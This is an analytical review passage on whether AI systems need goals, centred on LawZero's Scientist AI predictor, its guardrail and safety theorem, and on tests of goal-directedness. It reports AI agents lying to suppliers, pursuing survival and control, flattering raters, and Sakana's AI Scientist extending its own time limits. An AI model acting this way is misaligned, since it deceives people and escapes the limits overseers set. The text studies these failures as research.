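Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that leaving such choices to people makes an AI system less intelligent as well as slower, because a system learns more efficiently if it can choose its own data.

Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 doses in increasing order. Cells survive every dose up to some threshold and die at every dose above it. A program that chooses its tests starts with dose 500. If the cells survive, it tries dose 750, and if they die, it tries dose 250. Each test roughly halves the possibilities. The threshold has 1,001 possible positions, since it may lie below the first dose or above the last. Ten tests can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, positions, so they are always enough to find it.

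A program that learns from randomly chosen doses finds the threshold only if its data include both the highest safe dose and the next one up. With 100 random tests, the chance of finding it is about 1%, and an average of about 19 possible positions for the threshold remain. A 50% chance requires about 708 tests.

The saving isn't always this large. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* relates the number of tests needed to the distribution of the data, the right answer and the accuracy required. For example, suppose exactly one of 1,000 unrelated compounds works. Testing one compound reveals almost nothing about the others, so finding the right one takes about 500 tests on average, whatever order they are tested in.

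Branwen applies the argument much more widely, to networks that choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and even how to design other networks. He adds that records of human behaviour lack the obvious mistakes that people avoided. Go programs trained only on human games, for example, can respond badly to a strategy so poor that no human in the data tried it. He concedes that systems that make these choices are harder to build and may need much more computation, but he expects them to perform better in the end.

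Most of these choices are much narrower than running a company, though. A program can choose doses by how much it expects to learn. If the cells have a chance p of surviving, the expected information from a test, in bits, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At dose 500, p is about 0.5 and the test is expected to yield 1 bit of information. At dose 100, p is about 0.9 and the expected yield is 0.47 bits. The program therefore picks dose 500, and its score doesn't depend on whether the compound cures anyone or sells. Branwen's argument is a good reason to let systems choose data, but it doesn't show that they need goals about the wider world.

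Even this narrow objective needs limits. A test on people might be more informative than a test on cells, and a score based only on information would rank it higher.

### Where unintended goals might come from

Bengio wants to avoid goals in AI because current training methods can produce goals that nobody chose. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he tries to explain the misconduct of AI agents in 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and blames both main stages of training.

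In the first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate human writing, including the goals of the people who wrote it. The desire to survive and to control one's circumstances is a common theme in that writing.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for answering correctly, completing tasks with tools, and giving responses that human raters approve of. Approval is a vague target, because raters sometimes prefer flattery to the truth and can't penalise a scheme they don't notice. After training ends, the model continues to act as if it were still being rewarded. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so a system that searches well enough for effective actions may pursue both without having been directly rewarded for either.

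Bengio presents this as a set of hypotheses. They fit the lies that some models told suppliers on Vending-Bench, but they don't explain why GPT-6 Astra earned more than the models that lied. Bengio expects such behaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers train them differently.

### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out LawZero's alternative, which has four parts.

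An automatic process first turns the training text into statements that are either true or false. If a company announces that its compound works, the process records only that the company announced this on a certain date. It records as fact only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for this process but don't provide a finished algorithm.

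**The Predictor.** A neural network then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, which is what someone should believe after starting with reasonable initial probabilities and updating them correctly on all the data:

P(y | x, D)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context and D is the training data.

Suppose the compound has a 20% chance of working before any evidence comes in. A company would announce success 90% of the time if its compound worked and 60% of the time if it didn't. After the announcement, the probability that the compound works is

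(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%

A model that imitated the announcement would output the claim that the compound works, whereas the Predictor would only slightly raise the probability it assigns to that claim. If an independent trial then gave a positive result, which happens for 80% of compounds that work and 5% of those that don't, the probability would rise to 86%.

For every recorded claim, the Predictor must also consider the hidden statement that the claim is true. This trains it to estimate what is true, even in subjects where nearly all the data consist of what people have said.

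**The Explainer** is a second model that proposes other hidden statements that could explain the data, such as "the compound blocks enzyme E". The Predictor estimates how probable each one is. If there is a 70% chance that the compound blocks the enzyme, a 90% chance that it slows the disease when it blocks the enzyme, and a 10% chance that it slows the disease when it doesn't, the overall probability that it slows the disease is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. The system can average over several explanations and show them to the user.

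**The outer code.** Ordinary software decides which questions to ask, runs any searches or tools, and decides which answers to release. It includes a *guardrail*, which asks the Predictor how much an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm. The measure is the change in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are

log(p / (1 − p))

If releasing an answer would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69. With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold it.

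### Training that ignores consequences

Accurate answers can have large effects, so the design also restricts how the Predictor learns. Bengio and colleagues call training *consequence-invariant* if it never rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or would cause, when people use them. This rules out reinforcement learning on future outcomes. Developers also can't train several versions, release them all and keep the most accurate. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, similar selection favoured learners that made their surroundings easier to predict.

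The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. A hospital could ask how many patients would cancel their appointments if it published a particular warning. Training would score the answer against what the existing data support, regardless of whether cancellations are good or bad. LawZero can later add the actual results to a larger dataset and train a new Predictor on it. However, a developer who kept redesigning the system until customers liked its answers would again be selecting it for the consequences of those answers.

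There is also a mathematical version of the requirement. Imagine two futures that are equally likely given the past, and swap their names everywhere. If σ is such a swap, Qₜ is the Predictor after t steps of training, and ν gives the probability of each training step, then

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Training that favoured one of the futures would break this rule, because swapping the names would change which Predictors it preferred.

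The rule protects only against preferences between futures that are interchangeable in this way. In one of the paper's examples, a number starts at zero and moves up or down, partly in response to forecasts. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards +5, because it would have to steer it equally strongly towards −5, but it could still steer it towards zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

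### What the safety theorem proves

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. They prove that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The definition of R sorts the untrained Predictors that training could start from into narrow bands by their distance from the Bayesian posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

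In the proof, the dangerous share of each band after training is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is also at most C × R. The theorem assumes that some finite C exists, and it is useful only if C × R is small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 important messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be modest because consequence-invariant training gives no signal towards dangerous Predictors.

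But a neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. If one Predictor in a million had a single flaw that made it underestimate every risk of this kind, at least one in a million would be dangerous, however many errors the harm required. The most striking number in the theorem's favour therefore depends on an assumption of independence that the theorem itself doesn't need. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but showing that R is small would be much harder.

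The theorem concerns only hidden goals, or errors that work like them, in the Predictor. It doesn't cover:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation
- deliberate misuse
- hazards that the data don't reveal
- training data that someone has manipulated
- several Predictors that interact
- an agent that uses the Predictor.

Even a perfect Predictor might not be safe with this guardrail, because small risks can add up. If 100 answers each add 0.05 to the log-odds of harm, the odds become about 148 times as high. A guardrail that checks each answer against a limit of 0.1 would release them all. Bengio and colleagues say that developers have to check or assume separately that the total risk stays acceptable.

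### Whether it could compete

If agents learn faster and do more, companies may have little use for a system that only predicts. Bengio and colleagues reply that people or the outer code can search databases and run experiments, then give the results to the Predictor. The Predictor could also learn from records of how earlier searches and experiments turned out.

This answers much of Branwen's argument. In the dose example, the Predictor could supply the chance of survival at each dose, and a few lines of code could pick the most informative test. Similar code could request an experiment, which could address the objection that passive data can't always separate cause from correlation. But the Predictor can't learn to choose experiments through trial and error, with rewards for choices that lead to discoveries. That would be a disadvantage if good research depends on skills that people can't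 write into the outer code.

Cost is another problem, because the full design can't start from an existing language model. Its Predictor has to train only on text that records who said what. Bengio and colleagues argue that their approach loses none of the information existing models use, but they haven't tested whether it matches those models' abilities. LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, far less than the largest AI companies spend.

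LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first to assess what other companies' agents do and block actions that seem too risky. That would avoid some of this competition, because customers could keep using the most capable agents. However, the Predictor would need to model those agents' plans well enough to detect the danger.

### Whether goals could arise anyway

The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. A strong predictor might learn to plan internally because planning helps it explain difficult data, and this could lead it to develop goals of its own.

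Bengio and colleagues point out that a perfect copy of the Bayesian posterior has no hidden goals, because the data and the initial probabilities determine every answer. It could contain a detailed model of a liar without lying. An imperfect Predictor with a hidden goal would have to give coordinated wrong answers about harm, which training would penalise. The Explainer might also reveal the goal, because its reasons must be stated in words and pass the Predictor's check for consistency.

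They admit that this last protection is incomplete, because a network may contain beliefs that it can't express in words. Their argument is strongest against goals that training rewards, since consequence-invariant training removes that reward. It is weaker against goals that arise as a by-product, because there it depends on R and C, which nobody has measured. The agent that ignored the coin also learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct.

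### When an answer changes what happens

A forecast can change the events it predicts. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor's forecast to remain accurate after people have read it, but several forecasts may meet this condition, or none may. If several do, the outer code chooses between them by explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that choosing an answer is an act. In his example, a founder asks an AI system how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. If the system answers 10%, they lose interest and the chance becomes 10%. If it answers 90%, they invest and the chance becomes 90%. An answer of 80% would also be accurate, but only precariously. The system's choice of answer therefore affects what happens to the company.

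Heitzig argues that asking what would happen if nobody read the answer doesn't help, because the founder is reading it. He proposes that the system should report a range, set by a rule that leaves the system no choice. Under fairly mild assumptions, one end of the range is the chance of success with no forecast. The other is the value reached by repeatedly announcing a forecast and updating it on the expected reaction. If the company's chance with no forecast were 30%, the updates would bring the forecast down to 10%, so the system would report 10 to 30%.

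This removes the choice, but the answer can still influence the outcome, because the founder may find a low range as discouraging as a low number. The range also leaves out 90%, which would have come true if the system had announced it. Heitzig offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling answer, but here the range would have to run from 10% to 90%, and the founder would learn very little from it.

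### How much agency the outer code restores

A few lines of outer code could make the Predictor part of an agent, much like Carlsmith's divided chief executive. The code would carry out whichever acceptably safe action, according to the Predictor, is most likely to achieve a goal. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a system can be an agent even if the Predictor isn't.

The advantage is that people can read the goal in the code and change it. But they may still write the wrong goal, and a search through many actions will tend to find ones whose risks the Predictor underestimates. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organisation is now researching Predictor-based agents, which the safety theorem doesn't cover.

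The outer code may need very little agency for research. It could choose the most informative experiment from a list that scientists have approved, and a technician could run the experiment. If the code also had to raise money, hire staff and decide which diseases to study, it would need objectives much like a company's.

### What exists so far

As of December 2026, LawZero hadn't published results from a working Scientist AI. It has proposed experiments to test its assumptions, and Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The experiments on LawZero's research page tested existing language models, which could often detect when someone had altered their internal activity.

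Research agents, by contrast, have produced results for more than two years. *The AI Scientist* (2024), by the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners, describes a system that proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote code, ran experiments and wrote papers for about $15 each. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. Extending the limit serves an agent's goal of finishing an experiment, but a predictor asked how long the experiment would take has no such goal.

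Researchers have since begun using agents in laboratories. In January 2026, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced funding for 12 projects to test AI scientists that propose hypotheses and run experiments. In October, Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an ‘AI scientist’* (2026) reported on a system that designs and runs its own experiments.

Anthropic announced in September that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) notes that AI companies present such systems as discoverers rather than instruments like microscopes. Critics reply that new knowledge comes from people working together with a growing collection of tools.

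Nobody can compare these agents with LawZero's Predictor until LawZero has a working version. A useful test would then be to give the same research tasks to a general agent and to a Predictor with a simple rule for choosing informative experiments. Each would design its own experiments, and one separate program would run both sets, so that any difference in the results came from the choice of experiments.

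An AI's ability to choose worthwhile research would be harder to test, because nobody can quickly check whether a question is important. For the same reason, developers have no obvious reward signal for training it.

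## Which of these systems count as agents

LawZero claims that its Predictor would have no hidden goals, and testing this would require a way to tell whether a system has a goal. An agent, as usually defined, selects actions because of their expected outcomes, but a system's behaviour and code don't always show why it selected an action. Researchers have proposed several tests, which give different results even for a thermostat.

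### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to avoid the question of what goes on inside a system by arguing that people are justified in attributing goals to it when this helps them predict its behaviour. He called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. The alternatives are to predict from the laws of physics or from the system's design.

Nobody can follow all of a chess program's calculations, but anyone who assumes that it wants to win can predict that it will usually take an undefended queen. Assuming that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C also works, but adds little, because a description of the switch gives the same predictions. Likewise, assuming that a weather model wants to be accurate gives no better predictions than knowing that its developers trained it to match weather records.

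The stance is more useful for a route planner, since "it wants the fastest route" is much simpler than a list of the junctions it searched. It is almost indispensable for a coding agent, because few people would guess that an agent asked to fix a reminder email would go on to edit the calendar unless they assumed it had a goal.

How useful the stance is depends on the observer, though. An engineer who has time to trace the route planner's search needs it less than a driver does.

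### Whether the system would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for agency. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

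The main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it starts choosing left. It also switches to left if they leave the cheese on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips the wrong way.

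Further experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice. This shows that the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once its weights are fixed, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process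 that creates them.

Some predictors are agents too if the training process counts as part of the system. Many reinforcement learning systems contain an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts the reward. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies the critic as a separate agent whose objective is to predict accurately. By the same reasoning, a weather model and its training process together form an agent that pursues a good accuracy score. ECMWF made its forecasts less blurred by changing that score. But the system has no objective concerning the weather itself, which its forecasts can't influence.

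A route planner can pass the test without help from its designers, because it chooses another route when it learns that a closed bridge has made a road slower. However, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the test requires a modeller to separate ordinary variables from changes in how the world works. The same planner is an agent if the modeller treats the traffic report as a change in how routes lead to travel times, but just a fixed rule for turning reports into routes if the modeller treats the report as an ordinary variable.

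A coding agent can adapt to more kinds of change than a thermostat can. If a developer changes the system so that editing a certain file no longer affects the program, the agent can edit the file, run the tests, see no difference and look for the copy that the program uses. Its weights are as fixed as the thermostat's wiring, but it can find out what its actions do. A strict modeller could still describe the agent as a fixed rule that maps everything it has seen to its next command.

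### Testing two recommenders

The causal test is most informative for recommenders, because it can show which effect a system adapts to. Suppose a platform can show a visitor either a sensational clip or a documentary, with these invented results:

| Video shown | Chance of a click | Viewing next month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clip | 20% | 60 minutes |
| Documentary | 15% | 90 minutes |

A recommender trained to predict clicks shows the clip, and one trained on later use shows the documentary. Suppose people change so that the clip leads to 90 minutes of later viewing and the documentary to 60, while the chances of a click stay the same. After retraining on new data, the click recommender still shows the clip, but the recommender trained on later use switches from the documentary to the clip. If the click rates had swapped instead, only the click recommender would have switched.

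Both systems are agents if their training is included, but only one adapts to how its recommendations affect later use. Without retraining, neither would switch in either experiment.

Real click data can make this distinction less clear. An earlier proposal was to train a recommender on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of on actual clicks. Its proponents argued that this would remove the incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how developers build the user model. If they fit it to past users' data, the data may reflect how earlier recommendations changed people. For example, if clips make people keener on clips, the next model predicts more clicks on clips and the recommender shows more of them. The recommender's behaviour then depends on how recommendations change people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed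 influence.

That interpretation seems too strong for an ordinary click predictor, which may only be adjusting to the effects of its earlier predictions, as in Hardt's watch-time example. This form of the test doesn't distinguish such adjustment from a predictor exploiting its influence on people.

### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number. They predict a system's actions on the assumption that it pursues a particular goal, then measure how much better this works than assuming it acts at random. The goal-based prediction gives each action a probability proportional to

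e^(βU)

where U is how well the action serves the goal on average, and β is how reliably the system pursues it. They choose the β that predicts best. The score is the average of

log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/k)

where k is the number of available actions.

In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives that direction a probability of 80%, for an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. More options or more decisions allow higher scores, which makes scores for different kinds of system hard to compare.

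The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies that reached their goal as well as possible on a small grid with a cliff. The score was 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it covered four squares. More policies succeed at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing that goal.

A thermostat scores close to the maximum for keeping a room at 20°C, even though the finished device fails the causal test. A weather model scores zero for any goal about the weather, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't score above zero for a goal it can't affect. But it could score highly for accuracy, because its forecasts affect its errors. The choice of variables can also make the measure meaningless. For example, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum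 score for the goal of producing exactly its own outputs.

Another problem is that the measure gives the same score for reliably avoiding an outcome as for reliably pursuing it. In the original table, the click recommender always shows the clip, so it scores 0.69 for clicks. It also scores 0.69 for later viewing, although the clip is the worse choice for that goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. But if the clip were better for later viewing too, the recommender would score +0.69 for a goal that played no part in its training.

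The same difficulty arose with the agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Both goals predicted its behaviour equally well until researchers moved the coin. The causal test has an advantage because it changes the environment and checks what the system does.

The table compares the tests. Kenton and colleagues discuss thermostats and recommenders themselves, and the other causal verdicts apply their definition to new cases.

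| System | Is assuming a goal useful? | Causal test, finished system | Causal test, with design or training | Goal that predicts its behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Barely | Fails | Passes | A steady temperature |
| Weather model | Barely | Fails | Passes for accuracy only | Accuracy |
| Route planner | Yes | Passes if traffic news counts as a change in the world | Passes | A short predicted trip |
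| Click recommender | Somewhat | Fails | Passes for clicks | Clicks |
| Coding agent | Very | Passes if adapting during a task counts | Passes | Probably passing the tests |

The last entry is a guess. MacDermott and colleagues' method requires running other policies in the same environment, and they say it may be impractical for large systems.

### Whether such measures describe the system

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and another observer could choose a different model. For example, a mouse going after a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, some protein or an end to its hunger. Each goal can predict the same behaviour, and adding more detail always produces another candidate. They also argue that Dennett's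 view allows several interpretations to be equally valid, so it can't support a measure of what a system's goal really is.

Looking inside a system may not show whether it counts as an agent. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks can implement the same goal in many different ways. The result is weak evidence about large models, which researchers usually study by examining a model's internal activity rather than by comparing the raw weights of many networks.

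A measure of goal-directedness can depend on which goals the observer asks about and still give an objective result. An observer may choose to ask whether a mouse is seeking cheese or protein, but offering it protein without cheese will show which it goes for. A developer can ask whether a coding agent is trying to pass the visible tests or to write correct code, and find out by including a faulty test that correct code would fail. Some goals will always be indistinguishable, but often they differ only in ways that don't matter to the person asking.

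Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues likewise describe their score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and warn that a low score doesn't rule out a goal. The objection is therefore much stronger against a single number for how agentic a system is than against tests for particular goals. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations with several agents, though they admit that these may not match how people later use AI.

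### Competence at many goals requires a model of the world

Another approach is to ask what a system must know in order to achieve goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable general agent must have learned to predict its environment. The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe them fully and can get from any state to any other, and the effects of actions don't change over time.
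- The agent has at least two possible actions, and always responds in the same way to the same goal and history.
- The agent can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps in order, including goals that offer a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state. Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate P with an error of at most

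√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot must pull a stiff lever 100 times, and the probability that the lever moves is unknown. The robot first presses a red or a blue button. If it presses red, it succeeds if the lever moves at most k times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the lever moves more than k times. A competent robot presses the button that gives it the better chance of success. If it switches from blue to red when k reaches about 70, we can infer that the lever moves about 70% of the time. The robot's choices reveal this probability even if nobody programmed it to make predictions.

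If a lever moves half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 reveals that probability to within about 0.11 when n = 51 and about 0.011 when n = 5,001. At n = 5,001, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible reveals it to within about 0.03. Even an unreliable agent therefore needs accurate knowledge to pursue long goals.

Richens and colleagues also prove that this result doesn't hold for agents concerned only with the next step. Such an agent can choose perfectly even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities of what happens next. For example, a thermostat doesn't need a model of the building, nor does a recommender that considers only the next click need a model of how tastes change.

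In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the recovered model became more accurate as agents learned to achieve longer goals. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last condition. Real coding agents also violate the conditions, because they can't see everything that affects a program. The theorem therefore makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that they contain predictive knowledge.

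The converse doesn't follow, because planning needs a goal as well as a model of the world. An accurate model of a building can be used to heat it or cool it, but choosing between them requires a goal. A system could therefore have all the knowledge of a general agent without pursuing any goal. This supports LawZero's view that knowledge and goals can be separated, although it doesn't show that training will keep them separate. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, only that its policy contains the information.

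### Grading systems by degree

Since the tests give conflicting results for simple systems, some researchers prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue for keeping a threshold, because people rely on machines but trust agents, and give machines and agents different responsibilities. Their threshold requires a system's actions and goals to depend on its individual experience, its abilities and its surroundings. They concluded that the language models of the time did not meet it.

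In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Ian Foster (2026) also distinguishes systems that carry out a policy specified in advance, such as thermostats, from systems that generate one while running, such as coding agents. A coding agent works out a course of action from a written goal, using tools that nobody modelled for that task. The distinction is useful for engineers, who can specify a thermostat's behaviour beforehand but have to set budgets and limits for an agent.

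For regulators, one threshold may be too crude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- *Autonomy*: how far the system can act without human direction.
- *Efficacy*: how much it can change its environment, and whether that environment is simulated, reached through people, or physical.
- *Goal complexity*: how well it can divide a goal into parts and balance them.
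- *Generality*: how many kinds of task it can do.

They grade four systems as follows:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The grades help people decide how much and what kind of supervision a system needs. They can also change when people use the same model differently. Google's cooling system at first acted on the plant through people, then began to control it directly. Its environment therefore became a physical one, and if its impact counts as intermediate, its efficacy rose from 3 to 4.

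But the grades don't measure how strongly a system pursues an outcome. AlphaGo scores lower than ChatGPT-3.5 on goal complexity, although AlphaGo searches thousands of continuations for a win and ChatGPT-3.5 mostly answers questions.

LawZero's scheme divides agency into *affordances* (what a system can do and observe), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the dangers it describes require all three. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) aim to limit affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence. The scheme is therefore most useful to designers, who can ask which property to reduce.

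LawZero's idea of goal-directedness is unusually broad. Under it, a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not goal-directed, but one whose developers artificially give double weight to one class has a preference. For example, a rain forecaster trained to treat missed rain as twice as bad as a false alarm would have a slight preference for forecasting rain, even though it wouldn't choose forecasts for their effects on anyone. As in the umbrella example, developers can avoid this preference by training the forecaster to give accurate probabilities and letting users decide how likely rain must be before they act.

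*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses a different set of three dimensions, which are independent operation, *goal persistence* and *preference rigidity*. The last two would help with the dispute over whether long tasks require lasting desires. Goal persistence is how well a system keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, and preference rigidity is how far it keeps the same preferences from one task to another. Soares's critics expect capable systems to have high persistence without much rigidity, whereas Soares expects the two to go together. Changing the simulated shopkeeper's objective mid-year would test both.

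The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", for explicit or implicit objectives. A learned weather model, a recommender and a coding agent all fit this definition, but a simple thermostat doesn't, because it only follows a rule that people wrote.

This definition helps determine which systems the law covers, but not which ones are agents. Many of the Act's requirements depend on what people use a system for, so a model that only predicts whether loan applicants will repay can count as high-risk even if an agent that spends days programming a video game does not.
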